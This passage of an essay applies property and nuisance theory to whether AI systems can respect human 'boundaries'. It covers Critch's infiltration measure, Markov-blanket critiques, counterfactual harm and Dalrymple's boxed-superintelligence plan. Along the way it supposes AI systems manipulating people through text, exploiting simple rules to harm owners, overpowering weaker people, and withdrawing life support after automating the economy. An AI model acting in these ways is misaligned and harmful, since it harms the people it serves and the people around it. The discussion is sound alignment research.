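Merrill and Smith assume that some authority can announce and enforce the lines. The economist David Friedman, who made the objection about the lamp, tried to explain property without relying on law or morality. *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (Friedman 1994) uses the idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. In his example, two people see the same list of numbers and win a reward if they separately choose the same one. Two mathematicians would probably choose 2, the only even prime, while other people would be more likely to choose 100.

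Friedman then imagines two people with farms in a place without law. Each can steal from the other, and both would gain by agreeing on who owns what. If they are about equally strong and a stream runs between the farms, they will probably settle on the stream as the boundary. If one later demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse, even if he would lose more by fighting than by paying, because one payment would leave no natural limit to further demands. In *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Friedman describes civil order as a set of "imaginary lines" that people will accept large losses to defend.

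Friedman's account works especially well for the body, which he calls natural property. I can move my arm by deciding to, but someone else would need force or threats to move it. This is true even without law, so a rule that gives people their own bodies is much easier to enforce than one that gives them each other's. A fence has some of the same advantages, because both sides can see it and tell when someone has crossed it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has since conjectured that respect for boundaries is itself a focal norm.

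The two farmers can treat the stream as a boundary without thinking that it divides the land justly. This appeals to anyone who wants AI systems to respect boundaries without first settling what is just. But a convention can also keep an unjust boundary in place. Friedman himself thinks it highly probable that any given piece of property has been unjustly seized at least once, and observes that billions of people respect property claims anyway.

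### When several lines are equally clear

If a road also ran between the two farms, some distance from the stream, the farmers would have two obvious boundaries and might fight over the land between the road and the stream. Friedman stresses that a focal point depends on the categories people use. He expects violent conflict to be especially likely where cultures meet, because people there may see different options as the obvious one. Schlicht (1995), closely following David Hume, argues that the human tendencies that help to form and stabilise property also produce conflicting convictions about it.

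Often the law supplies the categories. Friedman says that if a court has recognised rights in water but not in air, he will fight anyone who pollutes his stretch of the river, but he will put up with smoke from a neighbour's soap factory or try to pay the neighbour to stop. He thinks people might go on behaving this way even if the state could no longer enforce the rule. Convention would then explain why the boundary between the two kinds of pollution lasted, although the court had originally set it.

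Merrill and Smith suggest choosing among clear rules by picking the one that fits the boundaries people already know. They use this to explain why people throughout Shasta County expected cattle owners to keep their animals in, even where ranchers far outnumbered farmers and fencing the cattle out might have been cheaper. The expectation is a case of "keep off", so nobody has to learn a special rule for cattle or remember which part of the county they are in.

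Ellickson suggested another possible explanation, that cattle on the roads endanger drivers everywhere in the county. Merrill and Smith say that in the mid-nineteenth century, when there were many more cattle relative to crops, farmers throughout the American West may have been expected to fence cattle out. That rule would have been just as uniform. It excused only straying, and a rancher who drove cattle onto someone's land was still a trespasser. So simplicity seems to favour having one rule, while the choice of rule depends partly on what the cattle and the crops are worth.

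Nineteenth-century whalers had several clear rules for deciding who owned a whale. For most whales, the first harpooner kept the whale only while it was attached to his boat. For sperm whales, which were valuable and dangerous, he often kept his claim as long as he was in fresh pursuit. Finback whales sank and surfaced later, so the whalers marked them and paid a small fee to whoever found one on a beach. Merrill and Smith regard the first rule as the default and the others as exceptions for sufficiently important cases. Friedman points out that any two captains could gain by agreeing on who owned a harpooned whale, but a limit on the total catch would help only if nearly everyone followed it. No such limit developed, and the whalers hunted one species after another nearly to extinction. The captains' rules did not protect anyone else with an interest in the whales.

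Other conflicts also allow more than one simple rule. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from these writers.

| Conflict | One clear line | Another clear line |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Owners control the air above their land without limit | Aircraft may fly above a fixed height |
| Sunlight | Owners may build what they like on their own land | Nobody may shade a neighbour's solar panels |
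| Noise | No sound may cross the fence | Sound may cross the fence until ten at night |
| Data | Whoever makes a recording controls it | Whoever appears in a recording controls it |

An old legal maxim supports the first rule about airspace, and courts still follow the maxim for overhanging branches and mineral rights. They made an exception for aircraft because aviation was too useful to give every landowner a veto. Merrill and Smith accept the need for this exception. Lack of clarity can't be the reason for it, since the maxim was already clear before anyone flew.

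On sunlight, Merrill and Smith's approach seems to favour the homeowner, because they presume that A is harming B if A sends particles or waves into the space above B's land, and casting a shadow does not do that. But their reason for simple lines is weaker here, since passing strangers do not need to know who owns the light, and a builder who does need to know has only a few neighbours to ask about. By their own account, detailed rules about particular uses are most practical in such cases. To write those rules, someone would have to decide how much sun a garden should have and how much building to give up for it.

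The presumption about waves would also cover every sound that crosses a fence. But Merrill and Smith, like the judges in *Sturges v. Bridgman*, allow for the character of the area, so in practice the rule varies from place to place.

Boundaries are even harder to choose for data. Suppose the homeowner's camera records the neighbour in her garden. A rule about physical crossings would favour the homeowner, because if anything crosses the fence, it is light travelling from the neighbour's side to the camera. But Merrill and Smith count privacy among the rights that bind everyone, and "don't film people in their gardens" is about as easy to understand as "keep off". Until one of these rules becomes customary, neither simplicity nor convention gives much reason to choose between them.

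### If an AI system can measure and bargain cheaply

Merrill and Smith's "Coase corollary" holds that if transaction costs were zero, people would maximize wealth whatever the nature and scope of property rights. They include in these costs everything people spend on defining, understanding and enforcing rights. They were not writing about AI, so the application to AI that follows is a reconstruction.

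If rough lines are useful because information is costly, they should become less useful as information gets cheaper. A delivery drone could look up a different rule for every garden on its route, and a builder's system could calculate the shade on a vegetable bed for each day of the year. Smith links how detailed legal rights are to the costs and benefits of defining them, so cheaper measurement should generally favour more detailed rules.

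These information costs may be smaller than Merrill and Smith suggest, even for people. Schroeder and Carlson (2025) argue in *Property and Information* that continuing to possess property after acquiring it requires no further communication. They quote the legal scholar Jonathan Sarnoff, who points out that people normally have to learn the rules only once. Learning could be easier still for an AI system, since a developer could give what one copy had learned to all the others. But people would still find "keep off" far easier to learn than thousands of separate rulings, particularly if the rulings kept changing.

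People would still need to understand the boundaries, even if AI systems did most of the measuring. The neighbour has to know when a system has wronged her, and if only machines could understand the rules, she would have to trust another machine to tell her. Clear rules also help people bargain. In *Trespass, Nuisance, and the Costs of Determining Property Rights*, Merrill (1985) argues that mechanical rules that are easy to apply are important in letting people exchange and modify their rights. Personal AI agents would probably benefit from the same clear starting point.

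Measuring a shadow exactly may not reveal how much the neighbour values the sunlight. Friedman describes two people who can have a dollar if they agree how to divide it. They can talk freely, but each gains by claiming to be unwilling to accept less than ninety cents, so neither has reason to believe the other. Faster negotiation would not remove this incentive to bluff. A system that could read people's minds might avoid the problem, but many people would consider mind-reading a worse boundary violation than casting a shadow.

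Simple lines are also easier to exploit when information is readily available. Smith warns that well-informed actors may use the structure of a property system for private gain in ways that destroy wealth. An AI system whose only instruction was to keep off other people's land could look for profitable ways to harm the owners without entering it, and a more capable system would find more of them. Smith thinks the law needs targeted rules and interventions by judges against such behaviour. An AI developer would probably need something similar, and would have to say which harms caused from outside the line count as abuse.

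A different problem for the convention argument is that a very capable system might be much stronger than the people it dealt with and know where they kept everything. Friedman's farmers settle on the stream as a boundary partly because they are about equally strong, and his examples of natural property include a gun that only its owner can find. A very capable system could still work out which boundary people found obvious, but it would have much less to lose by crossing it.

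## Critch's boundaries of 2022: does an information measure say who must yield?

Merrill, Smith and Friedman all rely on lines that people already recognise. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tried to define a boundary by measuring how information passes between a living thing and its surroundings, without relying on what people recognise. If this measurement could show which of two neighbours was crossing the other's boundary, the objection's second premise would be false, because a physical fact would settle who must yield. An AI system could then take the measurement itself and act on it.

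### The definition

Critch defines a living system by four conditions. The system is part of the world. It has a boundary, which roughly separates causes inside the system from causes outside it. Some features of that boundary direct influence outward and others inward. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep all four conditions true. This last condition is deliberately circular, since a system survives in Critch's sense only while its own decisions keep it able to make decisions.

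To make this precise, Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The last column below lists these parts for the doctor in *Sturges v. Bridgman*.

| Symbol | Name | What it contains | The doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Viscera | The inside of the system | Organs, thoughts and plans |
| A | Active boundary | Features of the boundary that the inside mainly controls | Speech and movements |
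| P | Passive boundary | Features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls | What reaches the eyes, ears and skin |
| E | Environment | Everything else | The confectioner, the mortars, the patients |

These parts need not occupy separate regions of space, but together they have to cover everything in the world without counting anything twice.

With a perfect boundary, the environment would affect the doctor's thoughts and actions only through perceptions, and the doctor's thoughts would affect the environment only through actions. Real boundaries leak. Critch's measure of the inward leak, infiltration, is

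Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Here t is one moment and t+1 is the next. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg stands for any way of combining the values at different moments into one number, such as their average or maximum.

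Suppose someone slips a tasteless drug into the doctor's tea and the doctor collapses. Even an observer who knew everything about the doctor's body, thoughts and perceptions would need to know what was in the cup to foresee the collapse. Infiltration is how much that extra knowledge improves the forecast.

The outward leak, exfiltration, has a matching formula:

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

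It is high when the inside of a system affects the world by means other than the system's actions, for example if a scanner could read the doctor's thoughts through the wall.

Critch then connects infiltration to decisions. A decision rule is a function r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A) that takes the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions and gives a probability distribution (Δ) over its next viscera and actions. The environment is not an input, so a decision rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The rule only has to predict what the system will do, whether or not those actions are wise.

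On this account, something violates an agent's boundary when it overrides the agent's decision rule, not merely when it crosses the boundary. Critch's example is two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA with Bailey. If Bailey's own rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too, DNA enters Bailey without violating Bailey's boundary. A patient who agrees to surgery is in much the same position, which answers the objection that surgeons cross boundaries.

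### What Critch claims for it

Critch wants AI researchers to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. People usually have to infer someone's preferences from behaviour, and may disagree about the result. Critch argues that a boundary has a relatively objective meaning that different observers can check. Critch also thinks respect for boundaries is not an arbitrary norm, because one can define it with concepts such as mutual information and causation, which do not belong to any particular set of values. Critch calls this last argument speculative, but suspects there is a theorem behind it.

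Critch cites the Belmont Report as evidence that people do converge on such a norm. The report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, includes respect for their autonomy. Critch regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has already had to adopt rules for dealing with individual people. The comparison is helpful, though an experimenter who injects an unwilling subject is a very clear case of crossing a boundary.

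The measure answers the objection only if observers can find each party's boundary without making a hidden judgment and can tell from the flow of information across it who should give way. Even if they can find the boundaries, the second condition is hard to meet in disputes between ordinary neighbours.

### Half a bit in either direction

This illustrative model comes from neither Critch nor Coase. Each day, a doctor wants to consult (D) with probability one half, and a confectioner independently wants to run a noisy machine (M) with the same probability. The doctor cannot consult while the machine is running. Let S denote whether the doctor actually consults, and R whether the machine actually runs.

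Suppose the law lets the confectioner run the machine at any time. On days when the doctor does not want to consult, S is "no" whatever the confectioner wants, so an observer learns nothing about S from M. On days when the doctor wants to consult, S depends entirely on M, so learning M removes one bit of uncertainty. The average is I(S; M | D) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, where I is Critch's Mut.

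If the law instead lets the doctor stop the machine on consulting days, the same calculation with the roles exchanged gives an infiltration of I(R; D | M) = 0.5 bits into the confectioner's affairs and none into the doctor's. The party who loses the right therefore suffers the same amount of infiltration in either case.

These figures depend on the assumption that the noise and the order to stop both bypass perception. But the doctor hears the noise, and the confectioner can read an injunction. If both count as perceptions, they belong in P, which the formula treats as already known. Both flows then disappear from the measure, because an observer who knows how noisy the consulting room is learns nothing more about the consultation from M, and one who has read the injunction learns nothing more about the machine from D.

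| | Confectioner holds the right | Doctor holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a consultation | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of days with the machine running | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Infiltration if noise and injunction bypass perception | 0.5 bits into the doctor | 0.5 bits into the confectioner |
| Infiltration if both are perceptions | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value if consulting is worth 60 and the machine 40 | 15 + 20 = 35 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
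| Expected value if consulting is worth 40 and the machine 60 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 20 + 15 = 35 |

Someone who followed Coase's fourth claim would give the right to the doctor under the first valuation and to the confectioner under the second. The infiltration figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot replace the valuation. They also don't help someone who rejects Coase's standard and wants to protect, say, whoever was there first.

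The measure would favour one neighbour only if an observer classified the noise and the injunction differently. The doctor could argue that pounding disrupts his thought even if he tries to ignore it, while a confectioner who reads an injunction can still decide what to do. The confectioner could reply that the doctor hears the noise and can move to another room, while officers who enforce an injunction will carry the machine away. Both arguments are reasonable, and an observer who accepted one would in effect be choosing between the neighbours.

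Another difficulty is that mutual information depends on variation, but a loss can be constant. If the confectioner wants to run the machine nine days in ten, the noise spoils nine tenths of the consultations the doctor wants, up from half. Yet infiltration falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.23, because an observer can now guess that the machine will be on. If the machine runs every day, the doctor never consults and infiltration is zero.

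The same is true of restraints on the confectioner. A permanent ban on the machine produces no infiltration, because the doctor's plans no longer help predict whether it will run. At the original values, the ban is worth 30, while letting the doctor stop the machine only on consulting days is worth 40 and also leaves the confectioner better off. An AI system that only minimised infiltration would still choose the ban.

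Critch could answer that φ should give some weight to histories in which the machine is silent or the ban does not exist. This would probably fix the problem, but someone would have to decide which histories to include and how much probability to give each. Researchers could also experiment instead of observing. DeepMind (2022) proposed a causal definition of agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and a procedure for testing whether a system contains one. Similarly, an experimenter could switch off the machine and see whether the doctor began to consult, which would reveal the effect of the constant noise. Lifting the ban would reveal its effect on the confectioner just as clearly. These experiments would detect more of each neighbour's effects on the other, but they would not show which neighbour should stop.

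### A knife and a locked door

A defender of the measure can reply that it was never meant for noisy kitchens and does much better with violence. Suppose a man stabs a woman from behind. An observer could predict the wound from knowledge of the man and his knife, but not from anything she saw, heard or thought beforehand. The attack reaches her body without passing through her perceptions, so her decision rule has no chance to respond.

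Suppose she had locked her door and the man found it shut. Coase would point out that he loses something too. But he discovers the lock by trying the handle, and what he does next follows from his own decision rule. An observer can therefore distinguish the stabbing from the locked door without knowing who owns what or how much either person values the outcome. This gives some measurable content to Epstein's idea that "A hit B" has a direction, which Perry had dismissed as a metaphor. Coase's treatment of the chimney would lead one to expect less, because the harm in a stabbing also depends on what both people do, yet the measure tells them apart.

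The conclusion that the man must yield requires an additional premise, such as that acts that bypass another person's perceptions should give way to acts that don't. This is an excellent premise for cases involving knives and secret drugs, and people with very different values would accept it. An AI system that followed it would avoid many of the worst things it could do to people.

The general rule has exceptions in both directions. A passer-by who drags the attacker away from behind also bypasses the attacker's perceptions and overrides his decision rule. A parent who snatches a child out of the path of a car does the same to the child. To approve of these acts, one needs to know who started the fight, or what the child would want later, and neither is a fact about the flow of information at that moment.

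Conversely, a robber who says "your money or your life" affects the victim only through what the victim hears. The victim's decision rule still works, and it leads the victim to hand over the wallet. A defender could say that the threat is wrong because it threatens a stabbing, which would be infiltration. That explanation does not cover a swindler who tells convincing lies or a blackmailer who threatens to reveal a true secret. This gap is serious for AI safety because many AI systems affect people mainly through text and speech, and a system could manipulate someone through a screen without infiltration in Critch's sense.

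The formula also differs slightly from the idea of bypassing perception. It measures how well the environment predicts what happens inside a system once perceptions are known, so a victim who sees the knife coming has less infiltration than one who does not, even if the wound is identical. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so its effect on the lungs counts in full, while wood smoke counts less the more accurately its smell reveals the amount of smoke. Rothbard's rule, by contrast, was stricter about smoke that people could see or smell. A version based on experiments could correct the formula by tracing the route a cause takes.

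No such correction would settle the dispute over the garden. Critch's examples of boundaries include a fence around a yard, so the neighbour's yard can be treated as the system. Sunlight then reaches the yard's edge as a perception, and the homeowner's wall changes what arrives. A court order against the wall would likewise reach the homeowner as a perception. Infiltration is zero in both cases. A homeowner's AI system told only to keep infiltration low would therefore put up the wall, and a system acting for the neighbour could threaten and sue to prevent it. Permitting every action that causes no infiltration would give the advantage to whoever acted first or had the more capable system. Calabresi and Melamed gave a similar warning about leaving entitlements undecided.

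### Which side is the agent?

An observer has to know which side of the boundary to protect before using infiltration. Swapping V with E and A with P in the formula for infiltration gives the formula for exfiltration, so the mathematics is symmetric between inside and outside. Critch recognises this and defines a "situation rule" for the environment that mirrors the system's decision rule.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames are a related model of agents, discussed the point in a comment on Critch's post. He had been thinking of the separation between inside and outside as symmetric, and he credited Critch with showing how important the direction of information flow is. But he argued that the theory did not yet need to treat agents and environments differently, and he preferred to think of the boundary as belonging to both.

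Garrabrant also had doubts about the split between actions and perceptions. He expected that some parts of a boundary would seem to be controlled by both sides, or by neither. Critch suggested dividing control using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Garrabrant found this a little too approximate.

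Applying Critch's suggestion to a dispute can leave responsibility unsettled, as the smoking chimney in *Bryant v. Lefever* shows, though Critch does not discuss the case. Smoke fills the plaintiff's room only if he lights a fire and his neighbours' wall is standing, so whichever comes second adds all the smoke. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and assigns half the control to the fire and half to the wall. This split doesn't settle whether the smoke is the plaintiff's action or something the environment does to him. Coase reached much the same conclusion without calculating shares.

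Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, prove a general result about this kind of symmetry. They define an agent as something that turns a history of signals into an action, and an environment as something that turns a history of signals into an observation. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa. An agent's empowerment is its ability to influence what it will observe, and its plasticity is the extent to which its observations can influence it. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity.

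The doctor and the confectioner are each part of the other's environment, so one neighbour's power to affect the other is roughly the other's openness to being affected. This is close to a formal statement of reciprocity, but it concerns influence rather than harm, and Abel and colleagues do not apply it to disputes.

Critch's fourth condition does not break the tie, even though a doctor makes decisions and a street does not. As Critch formalises it, any rule that predicts a system well enough can count as its decision rule. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, which usually last longer than those of living things. The rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock extremely well, so it can count as the rock's decision rule. Limiting the condition to rules that deserve to be called decisions would require a separate account of what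 a decision is. Even then, the condition would not help to choose between two people in a dispute, because both make decisions.

### Can an observer find the boundary?

Critch describes a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system from the rest, so that anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or the reverse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the concept as a tool for statistics. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe the edges of living things, and most of the criticism concerns his version.

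In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that this second use confuses a model with the thing it models. A statistician's blanket is part of a model, and its position depends on what the modeller put in. In one of Friston's simulations, particles drift until they form a clump. The analysis first picks out the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then traces the blanket around them. It also counts the electrochemical forces between particles but ignores the mechanical ones, without explaining why.

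Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee reflex to show how badly a blanket can match an ordinary boundary. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick respond both to the tap and to commands from the patient's brain. If a modeller labels the command from the brain as internal, the standard procedure puts the hammer into the patient's blanket, because the hammer and the command are both causes of the same event. They conclude that a modeller needs assumptions beyond the mathematics to find the edge of an agent.

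Critch's definition avoids some known problems. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal blankets* that the usual condition compares the inside and outside at a single moment, so it doesn't show the direction of influence. The condition also rules out old memories that no longer affect what a creature senses or does. Critch's formulas compare one moment with the next and treat the present viscera as known, so a doctor's memories of medical school don't count as infiltration.

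Rosas and colleagues propose an alternative that is also forward-looking, and they prove that a blanket of their kind exists for every way of dividing a system in two. The doctor has one, and so does the doctor together with the confectioner's kitchen. The existence of a blanket therefore does not identify an agent, though an observer has a reason to prefer the divisions that fit the data better.

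Moving agents raise a different problem. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat. If the variables in a model describe small regions of space and time, a blanket has to be a fixed set of those regions. When an agent might go left or right depending on what it sees, any fixed set must include some empty air or leave out some of the agent. A modeller could instead use variables that follow the agent, but would then already have to know where the agent is.

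The researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once its value is known, not only a fixed set of regions. Demski took this to allow quantities such as the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin is, accepted that the original argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and added a qualification to the post's title. But Wentworth agreed that the simplest approach leaves out something about where the agent is, and Demski thought that variables chosen this freely might lose the link to causes that Critch needs to separate actions from perceptions. Demski also remarks in a footnote that it is arbitrary which side of a Markov blanket one calls the inside.

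Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the idea on a simulated chemical reaction in which lifelike spots grow, compete, divide and die. Pearson measured, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), how much the inside of a spot revealed about a ring just outside it, and then how much it added to what the spot's edge already revealed.

| What the observer already knows | Dependence between inside and outside |
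|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| The flow of chemicals across the edge | 0.130 nats |
| The concentration of chemicals at the edge | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flow made the inside and outside more dependent, because the flow results from the difference between them, and someone who knows the difference between two numbers can work out one from the other. A thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as the spot's radius, screened the inside almost completely from what lay beyond. But a somewhat thinner band also screened circles of the same size that Pearson drew where there was no spot. The screening came from the way chemicals diffuse, so an observer could not have used it to locate the organisms.

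The test compared inside and outside at a single instant, so it does not refute Critch's measure, which concerns the next time step. It does suggest that a boundary may need to be thick to screen much. If so, the boundaries of neighbours who live close together would overlap, and the air or the party wall between them might belong to both.

Several writers think it is a mistake to look for a single boundary. Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stationary boundary for living agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces the single blanket around an organism with many nested and partly overlapping ones, each tied to a process that helps keep the organism going. Nave (2022) goes further in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, arguing that organisms have no stable blankets because they continually destroy and rebuild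 their boundaries. If a person has many boundaries, an AI system meant to respect them needs a way to choose which ones count.

The hardest boundaries to detect may be those between parties in conflict. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that searches unlabelled simulation data for groups of variables with approximate blankets around them. When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one. This was a small trial of an early method, and better methods may well keep such agents apart. But neighbours who fight over noise or sunlight are sharing a resource, and a program that treated them as one agent would find no boundary between them.

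Another commenter on Critch's post questioned whether one should start from fixed boundaries. The commenter thought that people have found boundaries so useful for getting along that they have begun to treat them as an end in themselves. A baby has no boundaries before conception and acquires them gradually, and a dying person may lose them over years. Two people locked in a tiny closet cannot keep any personal space but still have to get along. The commenter would therefore ask "what is an effective set of boundaries given our situation and our goal?"

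Coase asked much the same question about property rights. Someone who replied to the comment liked the examples of the baby and the dying person but objected to the closet, arguing that boundaries are not things people set or establish. This may be the right way to use the word for a person's skin, which stays where it was when the closet door shuts, but the two people still need some other way to decide which of them gets to sit down.

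## Individual sovereignty, survival and existing law as defaults, 2022 to 2026

Measuring the information that passes between two neighbours does not settle which of them should stop, so an AI developer needs another way to decide. Researchers have suggested starting from each person's control over their own body and mind, from what human survival requires, or from existing law. A developer could use any of these as a default, which the system would follow unless people agreed on something else.

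### Harm compared with what?

Attempts to define harm mathematically show why a system needs a default. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent survival rate, but of every hundred patients, the second treatment kills ten who would have lived without it, while the first kills nobody. Doctors prefer the first treatment, but an AI system that compared only survival rates would rate the two equally.

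Richens and colleagues therefore compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. For a simple list of possible outcomes, their formula is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and U the person's utility. The default action is ā, and P is the probability, given what actually happened, that ā would have led to outcome y*. The sum runs over all outcomes y*. An action does harm to the extent that the person would have been better off under the default.

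The authors say they have no general method for choosing the default, and they leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is that he gets no clubs, so she has not harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. A passer-by who does nothing for a dying patient does no harm on this definition, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does harm by the same inaction. In these cases, someone has to know what people owe each other before applying the formula.

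*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, but it too leaves open how to choose the default. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the right default in a euthanasia case, and therefore about whether the patient was harmed.

Another pair of examples from Richens and colleagues bears on the objection's second premise, that physical and causal facts do not settle who must yield. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob only in the first case, yet the two causal models are identical apart from their labels. To get the intuitive answers, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and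 include it in the shooting. The models leave out Alice's motives, which are also facts, so the examples show only that a causal diagram is not enough to distinguish the cases.

The garden shows why the default matters. This illustration extends the definition from one person to two by adding their gains, losses and harms. Suppose the extra storey is worth $3,000 to the homeowner and the sunlight $2,000 to the neighbour. Richens and colleagues suggest that a cautious system should subtract λ times the harm from the utility it is trying to increase, where λ is its aversion to harm.

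| | Default: no wall | Default: the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from departing from the default | $2,000, to the neighbour | $3,000, to the homeowner |
| Net value of departing from it, λ = 0 | 3,000 − 2,000 = +1,000 | 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000 |
| Decision | Build | Build |
| Net value of departing from it, λ = 1 | 3,000 − 2,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 | 2,000 − 3,000 − 3,000 = −4,000 |
| Decision | Do not build | Build |

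A system with no special aversion to harm builds the wall whichever default it starts from. Once its aversion to harm, λ, is above 0.5, the default determines whether it builds the wall. So a developer who makes a system more careful about harm also gives more influence to whoever chose the default. This is awkward because caution about harm is much of what people want from boundaries.

### Minding one's own business

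Chris Lakin, who compiled the survey of AI boundary research, has argued that boundaries can supply the missing default. He starts from the premise that nobody can reliably force other people to do things they have not agreed to. Alice and Bob cannot move each other's limbs or feel each other's feelings. Lakin calls this individual sovereignty and thinks Markov blankets could make it precise. In his view, if Alice cannot control Bob, she should mind her own business. People can then add duties through a limited number of government-enforced agreements, such as the contract between a doctor and a patient. Lakin suspects that sovereignty and these agreements may be enough to determine every moral default.

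This gives sensible answers to several of the hard cases. The doctor, unlike the passer-by, has agreed to treat patients. The clerk in the golf shop took Bob's money, while Alice the acquaintance promised him nothing. The approach works less well when Alice robs Bob of clubs he already has, because golf clubs are outside his body and mind. To explain why the default is that Alice doesn't rob him, Lakin would have to count property as something people have agreed to.

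Conflicts over shared surroundings are harder still. When Bridgman the confectioner had his workman pound sugar and Dr Sturges built a consulting room next door, neither man controlled the other's thoughts or limbs. If sovereignty means only that people may use their own bodies as they like, the pounding may continue, and Sturges may hammer on his side of the wall in reply. If it also means freedom from vibrations that other people cause in the air, nobody may make a noise that a neighbour can hear. The fact that neither man can control the other supports both readings equally.

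The two men had not made an agreement, so Lakin could say that one settles the case only by using the word broadly. Lakin already does this with the duty to rescue. Some legal systems oblige people to help a stranger in danger, and Lakin counts everyone who lives under such a law as having agreed to it. In that sense, the homeowner has agreed to whatever the local law provides about light, so the law decides who has the right to it and sovereignty adds nothing. A resident of Miami Beach has agreed that neighbours may block the sun, and a resident of Wisconsin has agreed not to build in front of a neighbour's solar panels.

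The approach is also uncertain in a case that matters more for AI. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagines an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive, all without touching anyone. Lakin replies that this would be a kind of theft if the system had promised to support people. Without a promise, the system has not interfered with anyone. In Richens and colleagues' terms, stopping does enormous harm if the default is to keep providing support, but none if the default is to provide nothing. The practical answer is probably to write the promise into the system's instructions before anyone depends on its support, which requires the developer to decide what the system owes people.

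People may also become less sovereign as AI systems improve. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin remarks that other agents are sovereign from our point of view only to the extent that we lack information about their internal state. To someone who had a detailed scan of a person's brain and could simulate it, that person would not be sovereign, and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. A system that could predict and steer people this well would have no practical reason to leave them alone, so it would need a moral one. Most people would readily supply one, but the default would then rest on a value after all, although an attractive one.

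### What survival requires

In a plan for safe AI published in December 2022, David Dalrymple asked for much less than a complete set of moral defaults. He hypothesized that humanity would very probably survive if certain features of the future, mainly boundary violations, stayed near zero. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) because it holds that a manageable list of prohibitions would be enough. The hypothesis also holds that people can very probably keep all of these features at zero with scientifically attainable technologies.

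Under his proposal, a superintelligent system would stay in a box. People would use only its plans for limited tasks over a limited time, and only if someone could verify that the plans met the safety criteria.

Dalrymple does not discuss Coase, but the reciprocity of harm is a problem for the second part of the hypothesis. If one feature counts every sound that reaches an unwilling listener and another counts every person prevented from making a sound, they cannot both be zero in a city. The prohibitions can all be satisfied only if whoever writes them has already chosen which of these people to protect. A short list makes this easier because it leaves out most of the conflicts.

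The wall would not be on Dalrymple's list, because losing the tomatoes would not kill anyone, so a plan to build it would pass the check. This favours the homeowner, but only as any rule favours people whose conduct it does not cover. The neighbour can still go to court or ask the council for a height limit. Dalrymple can reasonably say that a safety check need not settle the dispute, as long as it leaves people and institutions able to do so.

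According to an explanation of his plan quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the approach would probably not stop people from dying of cancer, which develops inside the body's own boundary, but it should stop them from dying of violence or pandemics. Violence fits the idea of crossing a boundary well. Pandemics are harder to fit, because infection happens when one person breathes out and somebody nearby breathes in, and an authority can prevent it by keeping either of them at home. The body's boundary does not determine which of them should stay there. Most people would accept some limits on the infected person when a disease threatens human survival, but people disagreed bitterly about such limits during Covid-19, which did not threaten human survival.

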